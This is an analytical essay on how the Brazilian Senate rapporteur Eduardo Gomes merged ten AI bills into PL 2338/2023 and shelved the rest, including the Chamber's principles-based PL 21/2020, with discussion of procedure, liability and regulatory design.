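# How Eduardo Gomes's Senate report on Brazil's AI bill handled the bills attached to it

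## The attached bills and the Senate procedure that joined them

In 2023 and 2024 the Brazilian Senate handled ten bills on artificial intelligence (AI), from seven legislators, in a single procedure. On 10 December 2024 it approved a single text under the number of one of those bills, PL 2338/2023, and shelved seven of the others without voting on them separately. PL stands for *Projeto de Lei*, an ordinary bill in the Brazilian Congress. The approved text came from Eduardo Gomes, a senator for Tocantins from the Liberal Party (also abbreviated PL). Gomes was the rapporteur, the legislator who examines a bill, writes the report on it and proposes the wording for the vote.

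One of the seven shelved bills, PL 21/2020, was much further along than the rest. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, had already passed this short bill of general principles, so it needed only the Senate's approval before going to the president for signature.

### Joint processing, base text, substitute and moot bills

A Brazilian senator can file a bill on a subject that colleagues have already covered. The Senate handles the overlap through joint processing (*tramitação conjunta*), in which its presidency orders related bills to move together and one rapporteur writes a single report on all of them. Each time it joined AI bills, the presidency relied on article 48, paragraph 1, of the Senate's internal rules, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official log of that bill's passage.

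A rapporteur who handles several bills together has to choose one as the base text, which is the bill the house will formally approve. The final text keeps that bill's number and structure. Gomes chose PL 2338/2023, by Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate. The other bills in the procedure are its attached bills.

PL 2338/2023 was the base text, but Gomes proposed replacing all of its wording with a substitute text (*substitutivo*), a type of amendment that rewrites a whole bill. The Senate numbered it Amendment 199. Senators therefore approved Gomes's text as PL 2338/2023, and that text could draw on Pacheco's original, the attached bills and other senators' amendments.

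Once the Senate has approved a text on the subject, it declares the attached bills moot (*prejudicados*) and archives them, because it has nothing left to decide about them. This is different from rejection. No senator voted for or against PL 21/2020 as such in December 2024. A bill can be declared moot whether the substitute includes half of its content or none of it.

The base text also determines which house has the last word. Under article 65 of the Constitution, a bill passed by one house goes to the other for review and returns to the first if it is amended. PL 2338/2023 began in the Senate, so the Chamber reviews it and senators decide on the Chamber's changes. Had PL 21/2020 been the base text, any Senate changes would have gone back to the deputies, because that bill began in the Chamber. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Gomes told the committee on 5 December 2024 that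 the process was a first step towards debate in the Chamber and then in the Senate once more.

### The ten bills

The authors and subjects below come from Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), a committee agenda from June, when all ten bills were still joined.

| Bill | Author | Subject | Joined | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL 5051/2019 | Sen. Styvenson Valentim | Principles for the use of AI | 3 Feb 2022 | Moot, 10 Dec 2024 |
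| PL 5691/2019 | Sen. Styvenson Valentim | A National AI Policy | 16 Aug 2023 | Moot, 10 Dec 2024 |
| PL 21/2020 | Dep. Eduardo Bismarck; passed by the Chamber | Foundations, principles and guidelines for AI | 3 Feb 2022 | Moot, 10 Dec 2024 |
| PL 872/2021 | Sen. Veneziano Vital do Rêgo | Ethical framework and guidelines for AI | 3 Feb 2022 | Moot, 10 Dec 2024 |
| PL 2338/2023 | Sen. Rodrigo Pacheco | General rules on the use of AI | 16 Aug 2023 | Base text; approved as a substitute, 10 Dec 2024 |
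| PL 3592/2023 | Sen. Rodrigo Cunha | AI images and audio of dead people | 16 Aug 2023 | Moot, 10 Dec 2024 |
| PL 145/2024 | Sen. Chico Rodrigues | AI in advertising (Consumer Code) | 21 Feb 2024 | Detached, 26 June 2024 |
| PL 146/2024 | Sen. Chico Rodrigues | Heavier penalties for some crimes using AI (Penal Code) | 21 Feb 2024 | Detached, 26 June 2024 |
| PL 210/2024 | Sen. Marcos do Val | Principles for the use of AI | 21 Feb 2024 | Moot, 10 Dec 2024 |
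| PL 266/2024 | Sen. Veneziano Vital do Rêgo | AI as an aid to doctors, lawyers and judges | 21 Feb 2024 | Moot, 10 Dec 2024 |

The committee's minutes of 5 December 2024, also from Senado Federal, wrongly attribute PLs 872, 5051 and 266 to Pacheco.

### How the bills came together

The Senate first joined AI bills after one of them, PL 872/2021, nearly reached a vote on its own. On 25 May 2021 the Senate put PL 872/2021 on the next day's plenary agenda, with Gomes as rapporteur, so his work on AI legislation predates Pacheco's bill by two years. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 872, de 2021* (2021) shows that Styvenson Valentim, who had filed PL 5051 in 2019, then asked the Senate to process the two bills together. Senators filed 17 amendments by the deadline on 26 May, and the bill came off the agenda that day. Gomes and other senators requested a debate session on it, which the Senate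 held in July.

PL 21/2020 then arrived from the Chamber. On 3 February 2022 the presidency granted Valentim's request and went beyond it, joining the Chamber's bill to PLs 5051 and 872. In 2022 the Senate gave these three bills to a commission of jurists to draft a substitute. The commission's final report entered the bills' file on 8 December 2022, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* (2020).

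Valentim's other bill, PL 5691/2019, stayed outside the group for longer. It had its own committee route and rapporteur, Senator Rogério Carvalho, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 5691, de 2019* (2019). Senator Carlos Portinho asked the Senate in June 2022 to add it to the other three, but the request lapsed when the legislature ended. In July 2023, after Pacheco had filed PL 2338/2023, which drew heavily on the jurists' draft, Senator Jorge Kajuru asked for PL 5691 to be joined to both that bill and the Chamber's.

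The presidency agreed on 16 August 2023 and enlarged the group to six by adding PLs 2338, 5691 and 3592. It sent all six to the Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA, from its Portuguese initials), which the Senate had created the day before at Pacheco's request. On 17 August the committee elected Senator Carlos Viana chair, and Viana named Gomes rapporteur. The committee had 13 full members and 13 alternates. Valentim, Vital do Rêgo and Chico Rodrigues held full seats and Rodrigo Cunha was an alternate, so most of the attached bills came from members of the committee that would recommend shelving them.

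Ten public hearings followed between 17 October and 1 November 2023. On 21 February 2024 the presidency added four bills from that year, PLs 145, 146, 210 and 266, bringing the total to ten.

Chico Rodrigues, who introduced two of the newly attached bills, PLs 145 and 146, asked the Senate to separate them from the rest, and the presidency did so on 26 June 2024. The log entry doesn't include a reason for the request. Both bills amend existing codes, which could be a reason to treat them separately from a general AI law, but PL 266 also amends existing statutes (on the medical and legal professions) and it stayed attached. If the two bills had stayed too, they would have been archived in December with the others. Instead each continued alone, and Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 146, de 2024* (2024) shows a new five-day period for amendments in that bill's first committee.

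The detachment also explains why versions of Gomes's report from before 26 June 2024 cover nine attached bills, while later versions cover seven.

### The versions of the report

The committee's agenda for 24 April 2024 already included the presentation of a preliminary report on the ten bills, according to minutes from the Senado Federal. The first formal version followed in June. The first two versions are full reports, and the later ones are supplements to the rapporteur's opinion (*complementações de voto*), each with a consolidated substitute text. The amendment counts below are based on the log's summary of each version.

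| Version | Attached bills to be declared moot | Amendments accepted in full | Amendments accepted in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2024 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 June 2024 | 9 | 16 | 13 |
| 4 July 2024 | 7 | 21 | 20 |
| 28 November 2024 (as read) | 7 | 26 | 29 |
| 3 December 2024 | 7 | 26 | 58 |
| 5 December 2024 | 7 | 27 | 58 |

(The two December lists both count Amendment 183 twice, once as accepted in full and once as accepted in part.)

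From the first version of his report to the last, Gomes recommended approving PL 2338/2023 and declaring the other bills moot. The only change to this recommendation came because PLs 145 and 146 left the group. The bargaining was over amendments to the substitute. Between 28 November and 3 December, Gomes moved four amendments from full to partial acceptance and rejected six that he had previously accepted in part.

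Routine committee business explains the gaps between the versions. The committee cancelled its meeting of 12 June, so it never discussed the first report. Gomes read the second on 18 June, and Senators Fabiano Contarato and Weverton asked for time to examine it. The committee then held hearings on 1, 2 and 3 July, and Gomes read the next version on 4 July.

The committee seemed close to a vote on 9 July but postponed it. Senator Marcos Rogério had filed requests to delay both the discussion and the vote. The news site Congresso em Foco reported in *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial para depois das eleições* that Viana, the chair, preferred to wait until after that year's municipal elections. The committee held one more hearing in September, on self-regulation, and did not return to the bill until 28 November.

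Gomes submitted one supplement that day, then read out another at the meeting, accepting six more amendments in part. He filed a new version on 3 December for a meeting that the committee postponed by two days, and made a last correction on the morning of the 5th. According to the log's summary, the only change in that correction was to accept Amendment 157, from Marcos Rogério.

### The votes of December 2024

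The committee approved the report on 5 December by symbolic vote, in which individual votes are not recorded, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024). This decision was not final because the bills were on a track that required a plenary vote, so the committee asked for urgency, which the plenary granted within hours. Senators then said they wanted more time to study the text, as Congresso em Foco's *Senado deixa votação de projeto que regulamenta inteligência artificial para próxima semana* (2024) reported, and the Senate postponed the vote to the following week.

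Between 5 and 10 December, senators filed 45 more amendments, numbered 200 to 244. Senator Esperidião Amin withdrew 14 of his own. Gomes, now also rapporteur for the plenary, recommended rejecting the remaining 31. The leaders of three parties, including Gomes's Liberal Party and the governing Workers' Party, had asked for separate votes on individual amendments, which could have reopened parts of the text on the floor. They withdrew those requests before the vote.

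On 10 December 2024 the plenary approved Amendment 199, the substitute, with one change of wording in article 44. The log of PL 2338/2023 lists four senators against (Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta) but gives no count of votes in favour. An approved substitute has to pass a supplementary round of discussion. Nobody offered an amendment in that round, so the Senate adopted the text definitively the same day without voting again. It sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

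The approval made PLs 5051/2019, 5691/2019, 21/2020, 872/2021, 3592/2023, 210/2024 and 266/2024 moot, and the Senate ordered all seven archived. At 21:50 that night, its archive office logged the arrival of PL 21/2020, the bill the Chamber had passed.

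## The Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, and the case for legislating by principles

The Chamber of Deputies passed PL 21/2020 in September 2021 with only 15 votes against. Nearly all of the bill's ten articles set out principles, meaning general aims and values to guide companies and later regulation. A prescriptive law would instead contain specific duties, prohibitions, procedures and penalties. Supporters argued that Brazil should start with principles and leave the details to regulators who knew each sector. Critics replied that the bill would give people harmed by AI almost nothing they could enforce.

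### From Bismarck's draft to the vote

Eduardo Bismarck, a deputy for Ceará from the Democratic Labour Party, introduced the bill on 4 February 2020. His draft was more prescriptive than the text the Chamber approved. Almeida, Zaganelli and Gonçalves (2020), in *Inteligência artificial*, write that it contained rights, duties and governance tools. The duties fell on "AI agents", defined as any person or body responsible for a stage in a system's life cycle. Agents had to give clear information about the system's procedures and criteria, protect it from cyberattacks and shut it down if humans could no longer control it.

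Early versions of the bill also allowed public authorities to request impact reports, which would have set out the safeguards for each phase of a system's life. This provision was removed before the vote, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's bulletin *House of Representatives approves the Brazilian "Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2021).

The bill's rapporteur in the Chamber was Luisa Canziani, a deputy for Paraná who then belonged to the Brazilian Labour Party. A speaker in the Senado Federal debate on AI in July 2021 noted that the bill was already moving under urgency, a fast track to the plenary. The Chamber's science and technology committee held a public hearing, where Bruno Bioni, the founder of Data Privacy Brasil, spoke. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021) followed in September and included a table of suggested changes to the bill's wording.

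Canziani presented her substitute text on 28 September 2021, and the plenary passed it the next day. Bismarck had filed the bill nearly twenty months earlier, but deputies had the final version for a day at most. Motions to take it off the agenda and to postpone the debate by one session did not stop it. Six deputies, including Canziani, then spoke in the discussion, according to the official summary of the sitting, Câmara dos Deputados' *Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária (Virtual) de 29/09/2021* (2021).

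One of the six, Leo de Brito of the Workers' Party, had argued that the text needed adjustments. He withdrew his party's obstruction and backed the bill. Only the Socialism and Liberty Party opposed it, Congresso em Foco reported, and its deputy Talíria Petrone objected that there had been too little discussion and too few public hearings. The Chamber passed the bill by 413 votes to 15, according to TozziniFreire.

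The Workers' Party then lost votes on two amendments. One would have required an impact study, with a public report, before high-risk AI was developed. Accounts of the other differ. Congresso em Foco says it would have let users take part in preventing discrimination by AI programs, while TozziniFreire says it concerned diversity measures in public administration.

### What the ten articles contain

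The Câmara dos Deputados dated the approved text 30 September 2021. Article 1 defines its scope as foundations and principles for developing and applying AI, plus guidelines for public authorities.

Article 2 defines an AI system as one that works from objectives set by humans and can learn to perceive, interpret and interact with its environment by making predictions, recommendations, classifications or decisions. Its examples of techniques include machine learning, systems based on knowledge or logic, and statistical methods. The law does not cover automation that only follows preset parameters. A rule-based program that cannot learn would therefore not be covered, even though logic-based systems are on the list.

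Article 3 sets seven objectives for applying AI in Brazil, including scientific and technological development, productivity, better public services and environmental protection. Article 4 lists fifteen foundations, including free enterprise, human rights and national defence. One is self-regulation through codes of conduct, which companies could cite as an indication that they complied with the law. Another is harmony with existing statutes, including the general data protection law (LGPD in Portuguese) and the Consumer Code.

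The eight principles in article 5 are mostly soft. The one on neutrality is expressly a recommendation that developers and operators try to identify and reduce unlawful bias. Two others are more concrete:

- **Transparency.** People have a right to know when they are communicating directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and who operates it. Where there is a relevant risk to fundamental rights, they may also learn the general criteria by which it works. Trade secrets limit all of this.
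- **Availability of data.** Training an AI system on copyrighted works does not infringe copyright, provided that it does not affect the owner's normal exploitation of the work.

Article 6, on how public authorities should regulate AI, is the longest and most contested article. Article 7 has nine guidelines for how federal, state and municipal governments should use and promote AI, including investing in research, preparing workers for changes in the labour market, and using regulatory sandboxes (trials of new products under special rules).

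Article 8 leaves the details to sector bodies with technical competence, under regulations from the federal executive. These bodies would "establish rights, duties and responsibilities", recognise self-regulatory institutions and monitor how companies manage risk. They would have had to supply most of what critics found missing from the bill.

Article 9 reserves AI legislation to the federal level to keep the rules uniform across the country. Article 10 brings the law into force 90 days after publication. None of the ten articles sets a penalty.

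### Article 6 on regulation and liability

The article opens with "subsidiary intervention", the principle that authorities should write specific rules for AI only when "absolutely necessary" to ensure compliance with existing law. This test is narrow. A regulator could meet it by showing that AI made an existing law hard to enforce, but a new kind of harm that no law addressed would not obviously qualify.

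Any action should come from the body responsible for the sector, and should be proportionate to each system's concrete risks and their probability. The regulator must always compare those risks with the system's social and economic benefits, and with the risks of similar systems that don't use AI. For diagnostic software, the comparison would include the errors doctors make without it. Before adopting a rule, the regulator must also hold a public consultation and analyse the rule's likely impact.

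The bill does not list high-risk uses or ban any uses of AI. If an authority finds a high risk in a particular case, it may request information about safety measures, within the limits of trade secrecy. If the risk is low, the authority must encourage responsible innovation through flexible regulation.

Under item VI, later rules on liability should be based on fault (*responsabilidade subjetiva*), unless a statute provides otherwise. In a fault-based system, a victim normally has to show that someone acted negligently or intentionally. The rules should also consider each agent's actual part in the harm and its reasonable efforts to comply.

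Two paragraphs limit this default. Paragraph 3 makes agents liable to consumers even when the agents are not at fault, but only to the extent of their actual participation in the harm. Paragraph 4 makes public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, liable for damage their agents cause to others, and lets them recover the money from an agent who was at fault.

### The case for starting with principles

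Canziani told the plenary that her text drew on the best international experience, taking risk-based management from the European Union and concepts of AI from the OECD. Congresso em Foco reported that she also said failing to approve it that day would inhibit investment in Brazil.

Business groups made the fuller argument in ABES's *Manifesto Multissetorial em Defesa do Marco Legal para a Inteligência Artificial* (2021), which went to Congress on the day of the vote. ABES, the software industry association, signed it with 14 other organisations, including associations of shopkeepers, credit bureaus and internet companies.

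Supporters of a law based on principles argued that AI would be used in work as varied as oil prospecting and farming, often without any personal data. They therefore wanted sector regulators to judge each use in context, with no bans in advance. They also noted that the United States and Europe had not agreed on how to regulate AI, beyond a general preference for a risk-based approach. They argued that an initial law of this kind could accommodate the outcome of that debate through regulations or further statutes. Detailed rules, in their view, would require close observation of real uses in each sector, which Brazil had not yet carried out.

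The manifesto also rejected a new authority and AI-specific sanctions. The signatories argued that Brazil already had a robust system for protecting individual rights and that public money was scarce. According to ABES, Loren Spíndola, who led the association's AI committee, likewise wanted to strengthen Brazil's existing sector regulators, given the early stage of the technology.

I find no better case for the bill than the one about timing, and it is a serious one.

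Both houses of Congress must agree to amend a statute, so a mistaken duty can stay in force for years, whereas a sector regulator can revise its own rules. The weakness is that the bill set no deadline for regulators to write those rules.

The campaign continued after the bill reached the Senate. On 25 November 2021 the entrepreneurship caucus, a group of members from both houses, wrote to the Senate asking it to take up and approve the bill. Three days earlier Senator Rodrigo Cunha had asked that the science and technology committee examine it first. His request never came to a vote and lapsed in August 2023, according to the Senado Federal log.

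### Objections on rights, duties and supervision

Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) set out the main objections in a technical note for the Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. They report that critics faulted the bill because it gave people no effective means of exercising rights, defined no obligations and did not provide for supervision. Critics also objected that it did not even provide for an algorithmic impact assessment and contained no measures to eliminate discriminatory or excessively dangerous uses.

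The bill contains one clear right, to information about AI systems. But it does not specify where people can complain if a company refuses them that information, or what penalty the company would face.

FGV (2022), a technical note from the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and think tank, described the bill as an ethical framework and recommended penalties for violating its guidelines, like those in the European Union's proposed regulation. Canziani had cited the European Union as her model for managing risk, but her text left out the EU's sanctions.

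Lawyers had raised a similar problem with PL 5051/2019, Styvenson Valentim's earlier bill of principles. Almeida and colleagues thought its lack of rules increased legal uncertainty. De Conti (2022), in *Parecer sobre a Normatização de Inteligência Artificial (IA) no Brasil*, argued that repeating broad constitutional values in ordinary laws makes those values empty and easy to relativise. (His remedy was to register every AI system as a legal person with its own capital.) Both criticisms apply to much of articles 4 and 5 of the Chamber's bill. The criticism about missing rules applies more strongly to the approved text than to Bismarck's draft, which had duties.

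Critics also objected to the process. *Inteligência artificial e regulação*, a presentation by Rená, a researcher at the internet policy institute IRIS, listed the Chamber's limited openness to participation alongside the bill's weak legal force. It quoted the government's own AI strategy, which called for giving interested parties enough time to work out principles and good practices. Business groups later made a similar demand about the jurists' more prescriptive text. According to the Senado Federal log, ABES and a partner organisation asked the Senate in February 2023 not to vote on that text before a broad public consultation.

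### Liability and the reply from existing law

In the coalition's note, Azevedo and colleagues also objected to fault-based liability. They considered it unfair to make the victim prove fault, because an AI system can behave unpredictably and even its developers may struggle to explain it. In *Princípios, direitos e deveres para o uso de IA (PL 21/2020)*, a presentation for the São Paulo industry federation FIESP, Vainzof (2021) also listed unpredictability and opacity among the features of machine learning.

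However, the note overlooks paragraph 3, which spares consumers from having to prove fault. The objection is stronger for people outside a consumer relationship, such as a job applicant whom a private employer's screening software wrongly rejects. The bill's limit of "effective participation" could also have hurt consumers by weakening the Consumer Code's rule that those who jointly cause a harm are each liable for all of it, although paragraph 3 requires respect for the Code.

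Supporters generally replied that other laws already addressed many of the problems these objections raised. The manifesto relied on Brazil's entire constitutional and legal framework. In an interview with Congresso em Foco (2025), Canziani cited the LGPD, the Civil Code and the Consumer Code and said that liability did not necessarily need new legislation.

This reply is convincing on compensation, since the courts can already apply those laws to harm from AI. It is less convincing on prevention, because a claim for damages comes after the harm and cannot replace a duty to assess a risky system before using it. Data protection law imposes duties in advance, but the manifesto itself stressed that many AI systems process no personal data. The bill relied on sector regulators for those systems, but some uses, such as hiring software, have no obvious regulator.

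### Canziani's assessment in 2025

When she gave that interview in May 2025, Canziani was about to chair the Chamber's committee on the Senate's text. She described her own 2021 bill as the product of a transitional moment, before ChatGPT had caught on and generative AI had become part of the discussion. She told Congresso em Foco that the aim then was a law based much more on principles, which would point Brazil towards the opportunities of AI while keeping to some central values, such as putting human beings first.

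She thought some of its ideas could still be used, such as digital literacy, which she said had since become the subject of a separate law. The closest provisions in the 2021 text are the guidelines in article 7 on training workers and on teaching with AI.

Canziani also said that the Senate's text was much more mature when it reached the Chamber, but she worried about what it would cost small and medium-sized developers to comply. She wanted deputies to reconsider risk management and whether copyright belonged in an AI law. Her own bill had included a copyright exception for training AI.

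## Why Gomes built on PL 2338/2023

The main reason Gomes gave for choosing PL 2338/2023 as his base text was that it was the broadest of the ten bills. It had general principles, like the Chamber's bill, but also specific duties and prohibitions. He made this argument in the first version of his report, in June 2024. He repeated most of it when he read out the second version on 18 June, according to the meeting transcript, Senado Federal's *16ª* (2024). By then the Senate had organised more than two years of work around PL 2338/2023 and the draft it came from.

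### The argument in the report

Gomes began with how much counts as AI. In the first version of his report, which Senado Federal published with the committee's agenda, he listed familiar uses such as spelling checkers, antivirus programs, spam filters and computer-controlled opponents in video games. He saw no significant risk in these and no need for specific rules. In other fields, such as medical diagnosis, he thought human supervision generally kept the risks under control.

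He was more concerned about systems that select students for admission or assess who can receive public benefits. Recommendation systems on large platforms could skew political debate and isolate people in like-minded groups. Generative AI could produce video realistic enough to pass identity checks, defame people or affect elections. A law therefore had to cover all these situations and provide the protection each one required, without obstructing harmless uses.

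Gomes then divided the other nine bills into two groups. He described five (PLs 21/2020, 5051/2019, 5691/2019, 872/2021 and 210/2024) as essentially principles-based, and wrote that PL 2338 generally covered them, though with "some variation" in the legislative choices. The other four were prescriptive but narrow, on subjects such as images of dead people or doctors' use of AI. PL 2338 did not cover those subjects, but he thought they had merit and should be included. He would therefore write a new text that combined the bills, starting from PL 2338, which would make the other nine moot.

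The drafting argument for building on PL 2338 is a good one. The bill had 45 articles, with chapters on rights, risk categories, governance, liability and supervision, so a new rule on synthetic video would have definitions to use and an authority to enforce it. In the Chamber's ten-article bill, the same rule would have been placed among statements of aims and carried no penalty.

Gomes's argument begins with the variety of AI uses, but this supports PL 2338 less than he suggested, because supporters of the Chamber's bill had started from the same fact in their 2021 manifesto. Both sides wanted rules to vary with risk, but they disagreed about how much of the risk classification Congress should do itself.

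Gomes accepted part of the regulators' side of that argument. Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, had proposed removing the supervising authority's power to change the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses. Gomes rejected the proposal because new applications appeared faster than Congress could legislate.

### How the jurists' draft became the centre of the debate

In February 2022 the president of the Senate appointed 18 jurists to draft a substitute for PLs 5051, 21 and 872, which the Senate had just joined together. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Bruno Bioni, who had spoken at the Chamber's hearing on PL 21, also served on it. The jurists held public hearings and an international seminar, and studied AI regulators in 31 OECD countries. They submitted their draft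 on 6 December 2022, according to Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022).

The draft was ready to serve as a substitute for the three bills. Instead, Pacheco used most of it in a new bill of his own, PL 2338/2023. Gomes wrote that this bill then became the centre of the Senate's discussions of AI.

Building on PL 2338 also fit the committee's mandate. When Pacheco requested the committee's creation, he gave it the task of examining the bills connected with the jurists' final report and any new ones on the subject. Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, presided over most of its 2023 hearings and later said that they had dealt with the original text of PL 2338. By the time of Gomes's first report, senators had filed six amendments to PL 2338 and 17 to PL 872, but none to the other eight bills, including the one the Chamber had passed.

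Gomes was still free to recommend another bill, but he was comparing nine texts with one that the Senate had spent two years developing and debating, and whose author was the Senate's president. That bill was broad because the jurists had written the draft to replace three of the other nine.

### The commission's reasons for going beyond principles

In a statement of reasons addressed to Pacheco, the jurists said they wanted to give rights to people whom AI already affected every day, through recommended content, targeted advertising, credit decisions and checks on eligibility for public programmes. They also wanted to give companies legal certainty, with governance tools and a supervisory system that would make the law's interpretation predictable. They denied that Brazil had to choose between protecting rights and developing its economy.

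Business groups feared that detailed duties would come too early, but the jurists thought companies would invest more confidently if they knew their duties and who would enforce them.

In the jurists' draft, duties increased with a system's effect on people:

- **Rights.** Anyone interacting with AI would have basic rights to information. If a system produced legal effects or otherwise affected a person significantly, that person could also contest its decisions and ask for human intervention.
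- **Governance.** All systems would be subject to general measures, and high-risk systems to additional ones. A public database would contain the impact assessments.
- **Prohibitions.** The draft banned social scoring, in which a universal score determines a person's access to goods, services or public programmes. Continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces would need a specific federal law.
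- **Liability.** Suppliers and operators of high-risk systems would pay for harm even without fault. For other systems the law would presume fault, so that the company had to disprove it.

The jurists also wrote that Brazil's structural inequality, and racism in particular, shaped the setting in which companies and governments would use AI. They therefore took definitions of direct and indirect discrimination from the Inter-American Convention against Racism and added a right to have discriminatory bias corrected.

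Their concern with unequal access to information is perhaps the best reason for a law to go beyond principles. Someone refused credit by a bank's software usually can't see how it reached that result. A non-discrimination principle is little use to them unless someone has a duty to disclose the criteria.

The statement of reasons is weaker as a reply to the Chamber. The jurists had received written submissions on a principles-based approach and gave them a separate subsection in their report. But the statement does not discuss why the three existing bills were inadequate, or whether it was too early for detailed rules. The second omission is more noticeable because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six days earlier. The jurists had written most of their draft before that release, and Canziani's 2021 text also predated it. By June 2024 Gomes had to add rules on general-purpose AI, meaning systems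 that can perform many tasks.

### Marcos Pontes's shorter alternative

Pontes, a senator from Gomes's party, offered the main alternative wording. His Amendment 1 would have replaced all of PL 2338 with 22 articles, fewer than half the original number. Because it was an amendment, the Senate could have adopted his wording and kept Pacheco's bill as the base text.

According to Gomes's summary, the bill went beyond principles and would have set duties for developers and operators according to a system's level of risk, judged by how likely it was to cause harm and how large its negative impact would be. The bill also had a chapter on liability and provided for a National AI Council to guide and supervise the technology's development. The federal government would have chosen the competent authority. A separate chapter committed federal money to training, research and cybersecurity.

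Pontes told the committee on 18 June that the law should avoid restricting the development or use of AI in Brazil while reducing the risks to citizens. He had started from PL 2338, taken into account what he heard at the hearings and removed provisions he considered too restrictive. He particularly objected to writing risk levels into the statute, because a high-risk use might later become low-risk, or the reverse. He wanted regulators, researchers, companies and civil society to review the levels periodically.

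Pontes also saw no need to hurry. He recalled driving at night on a foggy, potholed stretch of the BR-101 motorway, where he would let a bus overtake him and follow it because its driver knew the road. He argued that Brazil could likewise watch other countries regulate, copy what worked and avoid what failed. His argument about timing was close to the one made for the Chamber's bill, although his text was more prescriptive than that bill.

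In the first version of the report, Gomes accepted Pontes's amendment only in its principles. In the second, he said he had taken almost all of Pontes's definitions, foundations and principles, as well as the idea of a chapter on promoting AI. He had also provided for a multisector chamber and a committee of experts, similar to the advisory bodies Pontes had proposed.

Gomes doesn't explain in either version why he passed over the chapters on risk, duties and liability. Breadth alone can't be the reason, because Pontes's text also combined principles with rules. Gomes did say he had kept PL 2338's structure for the prescriptive part but removed some provisions that might make the law too rigid. That met part of Pontes's objection, but Pontes still complained that Gomes's text differed substantially from the one witnesses had discussed at the hearings. He asked for more hearings on the new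 wording, and the committee held them in July.

### Whether PL 2338 contained the principles-based bills

Gomes was largely right that the bills shared principles. They all called for AI to be transparent, safe and free of discriminatory bias, and to respect human rights, while leaving room for innovation and free enterprise. But principles this general are easy to agree on, and even here there was an exception. Article 4 of PL 5051 made AI systems always auxiliary to human decisions, a rule Gomes rejected when Valentim proposed it as an amendment to PL 872.

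The larger problem is that a longer bill can repeat all the principles of a shorter one and still reverse its main decision. Deputies had chosen to set out only principles and leave rights and duties to sector regulators, but PL 2338 put many of those rights and duties in the statute itself. Gomes refers to this whole disagreement as "some variation" in legislative choices.

On 18 June Gomes added that PL 2338 was meant to give concrete form and full effect to the principles in the earlier bills. This implies that those bills were incomplete and that PL 2338 completed them. That may be fair to bills with few provisions on how to apply their principles, but it is less fair to PL 21/2020, which assigned responsibility for applying them.

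Gomes said his substitute also incorporated the Chamber bill's "rationale" of decentralised regulation. He proposed a national system in which sector regulators would keep their powers and a central authority would coordinate them, and he cited British and American policy as influences. The substitute thus kept part of the Chamber's decision about who should regulate, but not its decision to keep the statute short.

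Gomes explained the change of direction most fully in a speech on 28 November, recorded in Senado Federal's *23ª* (2024). He said that Brazil had first debated whether to regulate AI at all, and that the Chamber had sent the "first message" that it should. The Senate had then considered how to regulate it. He said the process had begun with approaches that were either principles-based or excessively prescriptive, and had arrived at a balance between them.

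The Chamber had already chosen how Brazil should regulate AI, by relying on sector regulators, although this account makes its bill sound like a preliminary step. Gomes could have argued that this choice was outdated by 2024, and he nearly did when he cited the Collingridge dilemma, in which early regulation can stifle a technology while late regulation can allow irreparable harm. But a legislator can't use the dilemma to determine which danger is greater at a given moment. Gomes described the Senate's preference for more rules without showing why the Chamber's preference was wrong.

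He also applied the distinction inconsistently. In June he treated the prescriptive rules in PL 2338 as a reason to prefer it, but on 4 July he rejected two of Rodrigo Cunha's amendments on specific uses of AI because they did not suit the text's "general, principles-based character", according to Senado Federal's *20ª* (2024).

### Precedence among the bills and the last word

The Senate's internal rules did not favour PL 2338. Article 260 gives a Chamber bill precedence over Senate bills when they are processed together, and generally ranks older bills ahead of newer ones. The heading of Gomes's report followed that order, with PL 21/2020 first and PL 2338 fifth. The committee's agenda, however, listed PL 2338 as the main item, with the others joined to it. Precedence did not oblige senators to approve the Chamber's bill, and Gomes's analysis does not mention article 260.

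The choice mattered more for its effect on which house would have the last word, since article 65 of the Constitution gives it to the house where a bill originates. If senators had attached their long substitute to PL 21/2020, the deputies could have rejected it and sent the president their own 2021 text to sign into law, even though Gomes had decided not to build on that text.

With PL 2338 as the base, deputies can amend the bill or replace its wording, but the Senate can refuse their changes and send its own December 2024 text to the president. The Chamber can still block the bill by rejecting it outright, which would archive it, or by not voting on it.

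Gomes did not say in his report, or in his speeches to the committee in June, July and November, that he chose PL 2338 to keep the last word for the Senate. In July he did say that the Chamber would certainly modify such a complex text and return it to the Senate, but he said this to reassure senators who wanted more time that they would have other chances to change it. Keeping the last word could explain why he chose a Senate bill, but not why he chose PL 2338, because any of the nine Senate bills would have had the same effect. Only the argument from breadth distinguishes PL 2338 from the other eight.

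On 18 June Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, urged the committee to vote before the July recess, partly because he worried that another bill, which fell well short of this one, would otherwise prevail. Wagner did not name it, but he had just described a bill from the Chamber as far less detailed than Gomes's text, so he probably meant PL 21/2020. While that bill was pending, a simple Senate majority could have completed its passage through Congress. The Senate closed that route when it approved PL 2338 and archived the Chamber's bill.

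### The bill in the Chamber in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Chamber sent PL 2338 to a special committee. Its chair was Canziani, whose own text the bill had displaced, and its rapporteur was Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy for Paraíba. The committee could propose a return to a shorter law, but it could not make senators accept one.

In June 2026, Chamber president Hugo Motta said a vote awaited alignment with the Senate. By then, deputies had had the bill for about fifteen months. Article 65 gives them a reason to negotiate before voting, because senators could undo any change the two houses had not agreed on.

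## What the substitute text took from each bill and what it refused

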